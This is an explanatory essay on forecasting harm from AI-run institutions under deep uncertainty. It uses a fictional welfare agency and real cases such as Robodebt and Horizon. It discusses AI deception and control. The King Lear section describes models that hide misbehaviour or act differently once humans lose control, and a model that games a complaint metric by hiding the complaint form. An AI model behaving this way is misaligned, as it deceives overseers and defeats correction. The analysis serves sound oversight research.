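# Forecasting harm from social systems run by AI, and deciding how cautious to be

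## What deep uncertainty is, and what it means for AI to run a social system

People face deep uncertainty when they must choose a policy but do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how probable those outcomes are. Policy analysts use the term for long-range problems such as sustainable development. It also applies to the newer problem of estimating how much harm could follow if a society let artificial intelligence (AI) run its benefit offices, markets or courts. An AI-run social system is an institution, market or government function in which AI makes the consequential decisions and humans cannot review most of them. No society has yet handed over its economy, administration or law in this way, so anyone estimating the harm has no record to work from.

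The running example is an imaginary welfare agency that decides 50,000 disability benefit claims a month. Caseworkers decide them now, and the agency's director is considering whether to give the job to an AI model. All figures about the agency are made up.

### Four ways of not knowing

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) separated two conditions that people often treat as one in everyday speech. He used the word "risk" only for cases where people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. The agency faces risk in this sense as long as its caseworkers carry on as before. Suppose years of audits show that they wrongly refuse 4% of claims. The director can then expect about 2,000 wrong refusals next month, and if the errors are independent of one another, the total will fall between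 roughly 1,910 and 2,090 in 19 months out of 20. She cannot predict which claimants will be wrongly refused, but she can hire the right number of people to hear appeals. Knight used the term "consolidation" for pooling enough instances that the accidents largely cancel out.

Her position is different with the AI model. She can list some outcomes, such as fewer wrong refusals, more of them, or a wave of fraud by people who have learned which phrases make the model more likely to approve a request. But she cannot say how likely each one is, because there is no set of similar handovers to count. Knight reserved the word "uncertainty" for this condition, which he said usually arises because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian Uncertainty in the Regulatory Context*, uses the now common name, Knightian uncertainty, for cases where people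 can imagine the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, drew much the same line. He counted the prospect of a European war, the price of copper twenty years ahead and the obsolescence of a new invention as uncertain, but not roulette.

The director could still give a probability. Sunstein borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster, who noted that a political scientist could be pressed for the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is hard to imagine anyone acting on the answer. Keynes thought that people who are forced to act often behave as if they had made a sound calculation. One way they do this, he wrote, is by treating the present as a better guide to the future than past experience warrants. For example, the director might see a quiet trial year and assume that the next twenty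 will be like it.

Uncertainty of this kind comes in degrees. Sunstein calls it bounded when someone can set limits to a probability but knows nothing more about it. The director might be confident that the model's rate of wrong refusals will lie between 1% and 15%, but have no view about where in that range. If she could make the range very narrow, she would face something close to risk. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, similarly reads Keynes as treating quantifiable risk as the special case. On this reading, how uncertain a belief is depends partly on the weight of argument behind it, which is roughly how much relevant evidence supports it.

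So far the director has had a complete list of outcomes. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, the philosophers Steele and Stefánsson study what happens when the list has gaps, a situation they call limited awareness, also known as unawareness. They imagine a conservationist who wants to get rid of prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and is thinking of releasing a moth. She considers two possibilities, that the moth will eat the cactus and that it will not. It does not occur to her that the moth might eat native plants and become a pest itself. The story is based on a real case in Australia in the 1920s, where the moth did clear the cactus, though some other pest controls introduced there ended badly.

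The welfare director's table has one row for keeping the caseworkers and one for the handover, with one column for an accurate model and one for an inaccurate model. If she is unaware of a possibility, the table is missing a column, and refining the probabilities of the existing two won't reveal it. Steele and Stefánsson count a person as aware of a possibility only if she could consider it in the decision at hand without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. Unawareness in their sense therefore includes lapses of attention as well as cases like that of the early industrialists, who had no concept of a global greenhouse effect. Knight also allowed for the extreme case, in a single sentence about occurrences so unexpected that one could hardly call them errors of judgment.

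Deep uncertainty includes disagreement among decision-makers as well as gaps in what any one of them knows. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, defined it as when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, any of the following: the model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into the model, or the value to place on the results. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* still uses the same three parts. The first two matter most for forecasting harm, and the third matters once somebody has to choose.

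Economists at the finance ministry might expect AI to bring quicker decisions and lower costs to the welfare agency. Claimants' groups might expect sick people to give up after a first refusal that no human will discuss with them. Each side can be fully confident in its own probabilities, but the uncertainty is still deep because nobody has an accepted way to choose between the two models. Even if the two sides agreed on every number, they could disagree about how many wrong refusals to accept in exchange for paying claimants a week sooner. Lempert and colleagues proposed robust decision making for such situations. It is a search for policies that do acceptably well across many possible futures.

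Sunstein observes that ignorance can turn into uncertainty and uncertainty into risk as information arrives, which is a reason to wait. In guidance he quotes, which applied until 2023, the US government told its regulators that they could defer a decision for lack of data but warned them that delay has drawbacks. The welfare director could run a trial in one district and would soon have error counts. She would learn less from them about a country where every district relies on the same model and claimants have had ten years to adapt to it. Sunstein lists novelty and the interaction of a system's parts among the sources of uncertainty, and a local trial reduces the uncertainty that comes from novelty much more than the uncertainty that comes from interaction.

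### Three degrees of delegation

An institution can hand decisions to AI in quite different ways, and how much harm a mistake could do depends heavily on which one it chooses.

1. AI advises. The model reads each file and recommends an answer. A caseworker decides, and could have decided without the model.
2. AI decides, and humans keep a usable veto. Payments and refusals go out with no human signature, but staff can overturn any of them, and the agency can switch the model off and return to deciding claims by hand.
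3. AI decides, and humans could no longer take the work back. The caseworkers have left, nobody has trained successors, and no person alive could apply the rules as the model applies them.

Whether the agency is at the second or third degree depends on whether its veto is usable. Suppose the agency keeps five reviewers who each work 140 hours a month and need twenty minutes for a file. They can check 2,100 of the 50,000 decisions, or about 4%. Humans can no longer review most decisions, so the agency counts as an AI-run social system, but it remains at the second degree as long as it could put caseworkers back in charge. If the law lets the director switch the model off but she has nobody to decide the next morning's claims, her veto isn't usable and the agency is at the third degree.

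An institution can move from the second degree to the third without anyone choosing it. Experienced staff retire, the training budget goes elsewhere, and the caseload grows until only the model can handle it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar process across whole societies, where humans gradually lose influence over the main societal systems through existing trends and incentives, even without a sudden leap in AI capability. They argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning one that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

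As of October 2026 no whole society is at the third degree. Placing a particular firm, AI laboratory or government office on the scale is hard, because figures on how many organisations use AI, or how often, do not show the degree. A law firm whose lawyers read and sign every contract that a model drafts may use AI very heavily and still be at the first degree. In an AI laboratory where models write most of the code, the degree depends on whether the engineers who approve the code understand it well enough to refuse it, and whether they could carry on without the models. A small pensions office with one modest automated system could already be at the third degree if the last person who knew how to do the calculation has left. Turning the system off for a week as a drill would give useful evidence of whether an organisation can do the work without it.

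### What "unprecedented in scale" means

People who worry about AI-run social systems often say the harm could be unprecedented in scale. This claim can be tested only if "scale" refers to something measurable, and there are four measures it could refer to.

The most obvious factor is the number of people affected. A welfare agency affects its claimants and their families, while a system that ran a country's payments would affect almost everyone there.

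Simultaneity is the share of those people whom a single cause harms at the same time. The caseworkers' 4% error rate produced about 2,000 wrong refusals a month, with little variation, because different caseworkers made different mistakes. If one model decides every claim, and each month there is a 4% chance of a fault that makes it refuse everybody, the average is still 2,000 wrong refusals a month. But most months have none, and a bad month has 50,000. This is correlated failure, in which many decisions go wrong together because they share a cause. It removes the protection that Knight saw in pooling, because 50,000 decisions that share one fault behave like a single decision.

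Duration is the time from the first wrong decision until someone notices and stops the errors, plus however long the effects last afterward. Reversibility is the degree to which people can restore what they had, and how difficult that is. An agency can repay withheld money with interest, but it cannot undo the years a claimant spent homeless. An institution at the third degree may be unable to return to its former way of working.

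A harm can be large on some of the four measures and small on others. A payment failure that freezes a country for one morning is very large on the first two and trivial on the others. A bad rule that quietly strips a few hundred people of their pensions for thirty years is small on the first two and large on the others. A claim of unprecedented scale should therefore name the measure it rests on, particularly since wars and famines have already harmed vast numbers of people.

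### The argument for caution

With these terms in place, the argument for caution fits into four premises and a conclusion:

1. No precedent exists for a society that has handed its main decisions to AI.
2. Evidence therefore constrains forecasts of the result only weakly.
3. Past harms do not set an upper limit on the possible harm.
4. Some of the harm could not be undone.
5. So caution is justified.

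People dispute nearly every line of the argument. A critic of premise 1 can say that exact precedents are never available and that near ones may be good enough. Knight himself thought that even true uncertainties show some tendency toward regularity when people group them by almost any similarity, so the history of large bureaucracies or automated markets might provide some evidence about social systems run by AI.

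People object to Premise 2 in two ways. Some accept that no exact precedent exists but reply that the uncertainty is still bounded, perhaps tightly. Others deny that probabilities are ever missing. Sunstein, who thinks Knightian uncertainty is real, acknowledges that this denial is a standard view in economics. On that view, the welfare director always has some probability to work with, however weak its basis.

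The strength of premise 3 depends largely on how the harm is supposed to come about. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that accounts of this kind share the assumption that AI progress continues without interruption while humans gradually lose power. A reader who expects progress to stall, or people to push back once they notice, will consider the worst outcomes much less likely. Premise 3 still holds in a weak form, because it claims only that history does not set an upper limit on harm. That does not make harm worse than any in history likely.

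Premise 4 is hard to deny when applied to individuals, because some of them would die. It is much less certain whether a whole society could lose the ability to govern itself without AI and fail to relearn it.

The most disputed step in the argument is the one from "we cannot assign probabilities" to "we should hold back." Knight offers less support for it than his reputation might suggest. He held that a person facing one isolated case acts the same whether or not the uncertainty is measurable, because they form an estimate and treat it like any other probability. He added that sensible people rarely see a case as isolated, except when their whole fortune or life is at stake, and an irreversible national handover closely resembles that exception. That step also requires a rule for choosing. One obvious candidate is to avoid the worst case, but Sunstein sees serious problems with that rule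 when the precaution is itself costly or risky, gives up large benefits, or creates new uncertain dangers.

Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, starts from the same ignorance but reaches the opposite conclusion. She argues that rules built on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know in advance, and that some harm is inevitable while society learns. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, describes rival interest groups in AI policy. One supports the precautionary principle, which favours action against serious harm before there is proof of it, and the other supports a principle that favours innovation. Berkman Klein Center's *Radical Optionality*, the announcement of a talk at Harvard, describes a similar split between those who think we know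 too little and should do nothing, and those who think we know enough to regulate now. The argument for caution shares the belief that we know too little, but its policy is closer to that of the people who want to regulate now.

The argument's first three premises remain about as plausible if "harm" is replaced with "benefit". There is no precedent, forecasts are weak, and past benefits set no upper limit on what a well-run AI administration might achieve. Only premise 4 could therefore favor caution, on the ground that a handover is harder to undo than a delay. An opponent can answer that delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a claimant dies while a slow human office is still reading her file.

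## Checking which limits on past harm an AI-run system would keep

Past famines and tyrannies did only so much harm because something ended them. If whatever ended them would still work in a society where AI makes the main decisions, history is a fair guide to how bad things could get. In that case, premise 3 of the argument for caution, that past harms set no upper limit, is weak. The premise is strong only if handing those decisions to AI would remove something that used to limit harm.

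Anyone planning a handover can test this in four steps:

1. Take a real harm and ask what kept it from spreading further or lasting longer.
2. Work out what that limit required of people, such as their labour or their obedience.
3. Ask whether the proposed degree of delegation removes the requirement.
4. Ask whether anything in the new arrangement would do the same job.

Four limits are worth checking in almost any institution.

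| Limit | How it contained harm | What to check before a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers need people | Workers, soldiers and taxpayers could withhold what a ruler depended on | Could the institution carry on if staff and public stopped cooperating? |
| Human decisions are slow | People could object before an order reached everyone | How many people could a bad rule reach before someone noticed? |
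| Officials err separately | One official's mistake rarely matched the next one's | How many offices share a model, a supplier or a set of instructions? |
| People can replace those in charge | Elections, dismissals, revolts and deaths ended bad governments | Who could take over tomorrow, and could anyone stop them? |

These limits have always been loose. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states have led people to commit genocide even while depending on people to function.

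### Rulers' need for people

A ruler who ruins the population soon runs short of taxes, soldiers and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues follow the sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that states became more responsive to their citizens because they depended on them. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated armies had reason to pay for schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, need less from their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Even totalitarian governments have needed people to staff their police, and those people could refuse orders or join a coup.

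Kulveit and colleagues use "alignment" to mean how well a system, whether an AI model or a whole economy, satisfies what humans want. People keep their societies aligned partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because a society can't run without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think the unintended influence may be larger. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

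The erosion could start in the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US output and about 60% of output goes to labour, so today's economy is mostly people working for other people. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to firms that let AI decide, since AI works without rest and costs little to copy. Workers and employers who see this coming would stop investing in human skills, which would speed up the change. As wages shrank, so would people's share of spending, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. In the milder version, people stay well off but lose their say over what the economy does. In the extreme version, AI systems outcompete them for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

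*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real use of language models, describes a similar competition on a smaller scale. A team of humans and AI could displace purely human teams by being more efficient, even if its work departs from human values.

In culture, harm has been limited because ideas need human hosts. An ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI can write, spread and select cultural material, a destructive ideology would no longer need healthy followers to survive. The paper's early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users' accounts of Sydney went viral and ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.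 Sydney did little harm, and it spread because people found it entertaining, so it is weak evidence that AI culture could do without people.

The state depends on citizens for taxes, security and law. If AI did most of the work, taxes on AI profits would supply most of the revenue, and the state would have less reason to keep citizens educated and productive. Automated police and armies would need few recruits and would not refuse orders on moral grounds, and better surveillance would let a government break up protests before they grew. If AI drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might need AI just to find out what they were allowed to do.

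Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between the three systems can spread harm as easily as it can limit it. Voters can tax companies and governments can regulate the media, but the tobacco industry also spent decades using its money to sway both policy and public attitudes. Protecting people from harm in one system can also expose them to harm from another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people are protected from poverty but now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the same government also polices AI-made culture, it gains power over what citizens believe. Giving voters more control over the government makes it more exposed to whatever AI-made culture has taught them.

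All of this could happen without anyone planning it. The careers adviser 80,000 Hours points out in its profile *Gradual Disempowerment* that the first firms and politicians to adopt AI would succeed, which would encourage their rivals to follow.

### Would wealth, office or revolt protect people instead?

The fullest objection is in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the AI Alignment Forum. The critic accepts that human wages may vanish but argues that people would still have income, because they own the capital and by default would keep owning it. Even if AI systems earned wages, cheap copying would push those wages down to the cost of running the computers, and governments could tax whatever was left. People would also still decide which culture sells, because they would have the money to buy it, and those in high office would still give the orders.

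On this view, AI that does what its owners want leaves power with some humans and takes it from the rest. After only a couple of days' reading, the critic guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The reasoning behind this guess is good, because it is hard to explain why a few dozen presidents and chief executives, each with honest AI advisers, would all let themselves lose control.

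However, the objection does little to show that the old limit on harm would hold. Ordinary people were protected because their rulers needed them, and a small group with AI workers and AI police would need them no more than a machine would. The critic agrees that states would lose their incentive to look after ordinary citizens, so the objection rests on the hope that human owners would be kinder than their incentives encourage them to be.

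Ownership might also be less secure than it looks. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which entered the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Matthew Barnett, however, commenting on a forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment*, wrote that most people do not regret the aristocracy's decline, and that a gradual and peaceful decline of human power could likewise be good from an impartial point of view. But aristocrats lost their rank in an economy that still needed human workers, so their children could take jobs. People displaced by AI that does every job better would not have that fallback.

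Petr Jedlička raises a different objection in *Why do we need social singularity?*, which is that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse and treat the public as onlookers. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. He expects the professionals whom AI displaces to organise better than those workers did. He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which would make a single worldwide decline less likely.

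This is a real gap in the scenarios. But Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and a strike works only because the employer needs the strikers. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, while institutions still depend on the people resisting. Conflict also might not reduce the harm. Jedlička imagines groups whose livelihoods depend on AI facing a movement of people whom AI has shut out, and he thinks the struggle over AI could itself cause some of the worst disruption.

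The critic on the Alignment Forum also argues that a slow problem leaves time to fix it with AI's help. Mildly misaligned AI may not stay that way, because millions of fast AI researchers would either correct the fault or turn out to be so misaligned that the danger is the familiar one of AI takeover. Time helps an institution that can still change course. But early results may look excellent, and a welfare director who sees shorter queues every year has little reason to stop the drift towards the third degree of delegation.

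Finally, the critic questions whether handing over decisions is bad, since humans are selfish and often incompetent, and refusing to let well-aligned AI govern could be a grave mistake. That may well be right, but protection would then come from the AI's good character instead of the ruler's dependence on the public, and somebody would have to know in advance that its character was good.

### The slowness of human decisions

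Slow administration has protected people from bad orders, though it has also delayed good ones. Suppose 2 million people receive the disability benefit and a minister orders the agency to reassess them all under a faulty new rule. Caseworkers who get through 50,000 files a month would need 40 months. If a charity noticed the fault after two months, they would have applied the rule to 100,000 people, whereas an AI model could apply it to all 2 million in one night.

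Kulveit and colleagues list this speed among the reasons governments will want AI, which could put new regulations into effect almost instantly. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that once human deliberation has to compete with machine speed, institutions will treat it as an expensive bottleneck and rationally remove it. This argument is more convincing for a trading firm, which loses money with every second of delay, than for a court, where the law may require a hearing.

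Slowness is the easiest of the four limits to restore. The agency could cap how many people a new rule reaches in its first month. A cap gives people time to object only if somebody is watching the early cases, and the agency would be tempted to lift it after a few years without problems.

### Errors that coincide

When officials err separately, an agency makes a fairly steady number of mistakes, but that steadiness quickly disappears when their errors are linked. Suppose a country has n = 10,000 benefit offices, each with a p = 1% chance of failing in a given year (these figures are made up). The expected number of failures is n·p, or 100, whether or not the offices have anything in common, but what they share can change the spread around 100.

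Count an office as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of that count, its average squared distance from its mean, is p(1−p), here 0.0099. The variance of the total is the sum of n such variances plus a covariance for each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs of offices. Let ρ be the correlation between any two offices, where 0 means they fail independently and 1 means they always fail together. Each covariance is then ρ·p(1−p), so

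variance of the total = n·p(1−p) + n(n−1)·ρ·p(1−p) = n·p(1−p)[1+(n−1)ρ]

The standard deviation, a rough measure of how far a typical year falls from the average, is the square root of this.

| Correlation ρ | Expected failures | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 9,998 | about 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 99,089 | about 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 990,000 | about 995 |

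In the bottom row, every office shares the same fault, so nothing fails in 99 years out of 100 and all 10,000 offices fail in the other year. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the spread ten times as wide as it would be if the offices failed independently. If n is the number of offices and ρ is the correlation between their failures, dividing n by 1+(n−1)ρ gives the number of independent offices that would average out errors equally well. At a correlation of 0.1, 10,000 offices average out errors only as well as about 10 independent ones.

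The formula does not determine how bad the worst year could be. With p at 1% and ρ at 0.1, the country might face a 1-in-100 chance each year of losing about 3,200 offices together, or a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing all of them. The standard deviation is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowledge of the distribution's tail, where the extreme outcomes are.

Human officials are not fully independent either, because they share training and prejudices, and a minister can send them all the same bad instruction. The fair comparison is between how correlated their decisions already are and how much more correlated decisions might be if a shared model made them.

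The measurements that researchers published in 2025 and 2026 cover how often different models make the same mistakes on the same questions. This is narrower than ρ for offices run by AI, which the measurements do not give, but it is relevant to the obvious remedy of buying models from several suppliers so that they don't all fail together.

The largest test, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different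 companies, which makes it harder for a government to get both quality and variety. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

Later work also suggests that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Weaker models in the vote may explain part of the shortfall. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, against 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research on human forecasters.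 The human figures come from a separate study, though, and an event that surprises everyone raises the correlation in any group.

Some overlap between models' errors is also expected when a question has a tempting wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to allow for this. Each model answers every question five times, and the researchers count how often two models give the same wrong answer. They compare this count with a baseline that reflects how often the other models' wrong answers to that question coincide. The overlap above the baseline more closely reflects a fault that the two models share.

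Using several suppliers therefore helps a country, but less than it would if errors at different suppliers were unrelated. Suppose five suppliers each serve 2,000 of the imaginary offices, and the correlation is 0.1 between offices with the same supplier and 0.05 between offices with different suppliers. The average correlation is then 0.06, and the standard deviation falls from 315 to about 244. With unrelated errors, it would fall to about 141.

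When models make the same errors, that also changes who bears the harm. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants as ranked by a language model picked at random. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% may have been poor candidates, so errors may not explain the whole gap. Still, when models share errors, an applicant whom one model misjudges is less likely to find another that disagrees, and a benefit claimant who appeals to a second model could have the same problem.

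### Replacing those in charge, and the King Lear problem

People have ended bad governments by voting them out, overthrowing them or waiting for the ruler to die. An AI model doesn't age, so waiting won't work, and voting it out requires someone else who can do the job. The people nominally in charge can have a veto they are unable to use. For example, 80,000 Hours describes officials who find that they don't understand the AI systems running key services well enough to change them, and company boards that overrule their AI and see the share price fall.

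Even very thorough tests may not reveal a bad system before it becomes hard to remove. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* gives four reasons why apparent success in such tests can mislead. One, which he names after the cyclist Lance Armstrong, is that a clever system may be good at hiding its misbehaviour. Another, the King Lear problem, is that an AI model might behave well while humans are in control, with nothing hidden, and still behave differently when it is in control itself. The name comes from Shakespeare's king, whose two flattering daughters turn on him once he has given them his kingdom.

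More testing may not help. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the welfare director thinks there is a 90% chance that a model would stay trustworthy if given power and a 10% chance that it wouldn't. If both kinds of model behave perfectly while caseworkers can overrule them, her confidence should stay at 90% however many tests the model passes. Testing helps only if the untrustworthy kind sometimes misbehaves during testing. If it did so in 5% of test rounds, 50 clean rounds would raise her confidence above 99%.

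A model can behave worse after a trial without having planned to. Suppose its makers trained it to keep complaints low. During the trial, human staff run the complaints desk, so the model can reduce complaints only by deciding claims well. After the handover, the model runs the desk too, so it can also pursue the same goal by making the complaint form harder to find.

Voters face a version of the King Lear problem whenever they elect a president, since nobody can watch a candidate govern beforehand. They accept this because they can remove the president later. The problem is therefore most serious at the third degree of delegation, where humans could no longer take the work back. At the second degree, humans can respond to a bad surprise by switching the model off, provided its faults appear while the switch still works.

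### Limits that might survive or grow stronger

AI administration could also limit some harms better than human administration does. An agency can log every decision with its exact inputs, then run the same file again with one detail changed, such as the claimant's age. No one can do that with a caseworker, who would remember the first file and may not know why she refused it. The log is useful only while someone outside the system has access to it and time to read it.

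Correction can also be faster in an AI-run system. Retraining thousands of caseworkers takes months, and some will keep their old habits. One update changes every copy of a model, though a faulty update would spread just as fast. The agency that wrongly cut off 2 million people overnight could restore them the next night.

Kulveit and colleagues note that AI officials, if humans successfully control them, would not take bribes or build power bases of their own. They would also not refuse an order out of conscience unless their makers had trained them to. A model trained to refuse unlawful orders would refuse them in every office at once, which human officials have seldom managed, but whoever controlled the training could remove the refusal just as widely.

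Rivalry between AI systems might limit harm in some of the ways that rivalry between officials does now. One company's model could audit another's, and citizens could have AI delegates to argue for them, an idea that both Kulveit and colleagues and their critic on the Alignment Forum like. But the evidence on shared errors is discouraging. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the models that were less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right wherever it had made the same mistake. The effect was particularly clear for models from the grader's own company. Before relying on such an audit, a government could test the auditor on cases whose correct answers humans have already established, and count how many of the audited model's mistakes it catches.

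## Learning from the closest precedents

Critics of premise 1 argue that near precedents can stand in for an exact one. If so, the best candidates are government programmes that relied on computers, markets where software does much of the trading, and groups of AI agents (AI models that can act as well as answer questions). For each case, it helps to know how many people it harmed and how fast, who noticed, what stopped the harm, and whether the same thing could stop it if AI ran the whole system.

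### Welfare debts, childcare benefits and post office accounts

None of the three best-known government cases involved modern AI. Australia used a formula, the Netherlands a fairly simple risk-scoring model, and the British Post Office a faulty accounting system.

In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated process, later nicknamed Robodebt, to recover what it believed were welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight, but tax records showed only yearly income, so the process spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits. Averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so she seems to owe money and has to prove that she doesn't.

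Counts of the people harmed by Robodebt vary. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million. The New Daily (2026) puts the number affected at about 450,000, and the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a statement by the government that set up the commission, puts it at more than 500,000. RNZ (2025) reports that repayments and compensation have reached A$2.4 billion and that the royal commission found the scheme had caused multiple suicides.

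Automation made harm on this scale possible because staff working by hand could have applied a bad rule to far fewer people. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the welfare department had done about 20,000 such reviews a year by hand and expected to do about 783,000 in 2016–17.

People quickly objected to Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept relying on averaged income alone until November 2019. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how an appeals tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases during that time. Each ruling helped the person who had appealed, but the government kept using the formula for everybody else. The Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor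 publish important rulings of this kind, and that the responsible department make sure its most senior official hears about them.

The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists other watchdogs among the bodies that failed to hinder the scheme: the ombudsman, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal work. It also describes dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. Robodebt was finally stopped by a Federal Court case, followed in 2020 by the settlement of a class action and a decision to cancel the debts.

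The Dutch case began with an attempt to catch fraud in childcare benefits. A model scored applications for risk, and officials investigated those with high scores. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) criticised the tax authority for letting the model treat foreign nationality as a sign of risk. But much of the damage came afterwards from officials and judges, who read the law as requiring a parent who had made a small mistake to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The government first estimated that this had harmed about 26,000 parents, and it has since recognised more than 40,000 as victims.

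The national ombudsman criticised the tax authority's methods in 2017, and journalists and a few members of parliament kept asking questions. In October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, gave up its all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parliamentary committee blamed ministers, tax officials, parliament and the courts in its 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"). The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

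Britain took much longer to correct its mistake. The Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now supplied by Fujitsu, in about September 1999. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that bugs in Horizon sometimes made money appear to be missing from a branch when it wasn't. The Post Office demanded the money from the postmasters who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, estimates that UK courts convicted about 1,000 people on Horizon evidence. Families attribute 13 suicides to the false shortfalls. Williams could not definitively find that Horizon caused all 13, but he does not rule it out.

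Some Fujitsu employees knew before the rollout that Horizon could produce false data, and postmasters began complaining almost as soon as they started using it. But the Post Office kept prosecuting people in England and Wales until 2013. In 2019, some twenty years after the first complaints, a High Court judge accepted the main claims of about 555 people who had sued together.

The error may have lasted partly because punishing people for it produced evidence that seemed to confirm it. Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many of the accused to plead guilty to false accounting, because a conviction for theft would probably have meant prison. Suspended postmasters who got their branches back had usually accepted liability for the shortfall. Anyone looking only at the records would have seen thousands of people apparently admitting that the computer was right. English courts also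 presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, which was hard for a postmaster who couldn't inspect the system.

An AI-run agency could mislead its auditors in the same way. Suppose the welfare director judges her model by how many claimants win on appeal, and few do. The model might be accurate, or sick people might be giving up instead of appealing. She could find out by having caseworkers decide a random sample of refused claims from scratch, including claims that nobody appealed.

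### Would courts still put a stop to it?

The three cases involved different degrees of delegation. Robodebt came closest to the second degree, since the process could raise a debt without anyone checking the calculation, and the government could have switched it off at any time. Dutch officials and British prosecutors still made the decisions themselves, so those cases were at the first degree, where the machine only advises. These two cases weaken the idea that a human signature protects people, because a prosecutor who assumes that the accounts are right adds little protection by signing the charge.

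In all three countries a court had to force or confirm the change, and it could do so because its own work didn't depend on the faulty system. If AI ran only the benefits office, a claimant could still take her case to a human judge. If the same model also decided appeals, advised ministers on the law and summarised complaints for them, one error could recur at every stage, causing correlated failure in the institutions that are supposed to catch mistakes. Something similar happened without AI in the Netherlands, where judges accepted the tax authority's harsh reading of the law for years.

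How soon a faulty system is stopped matters as much as whether it is stopped. In Australia, the stop came about three years after criticism became widespread. If the welfare agency's model made the same mistake from its first month, a three-year delay would let it make 1.8 million decisions, at 50,000 a month, before a court intervened. A separate body that could suspend an automated rule as soon as several appeals succeeded for the same reason would shorten the wait. The Australian commission asked the government to consider setting up a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also wanted a clear route to review and enough openness about the algorithms for independent experts to examine them. These proposals would be useful for AI too, although openness would help less. An expert can see at once that a published formula averages income, but publishing a large AI model reveals much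 less about why it refused a claim.

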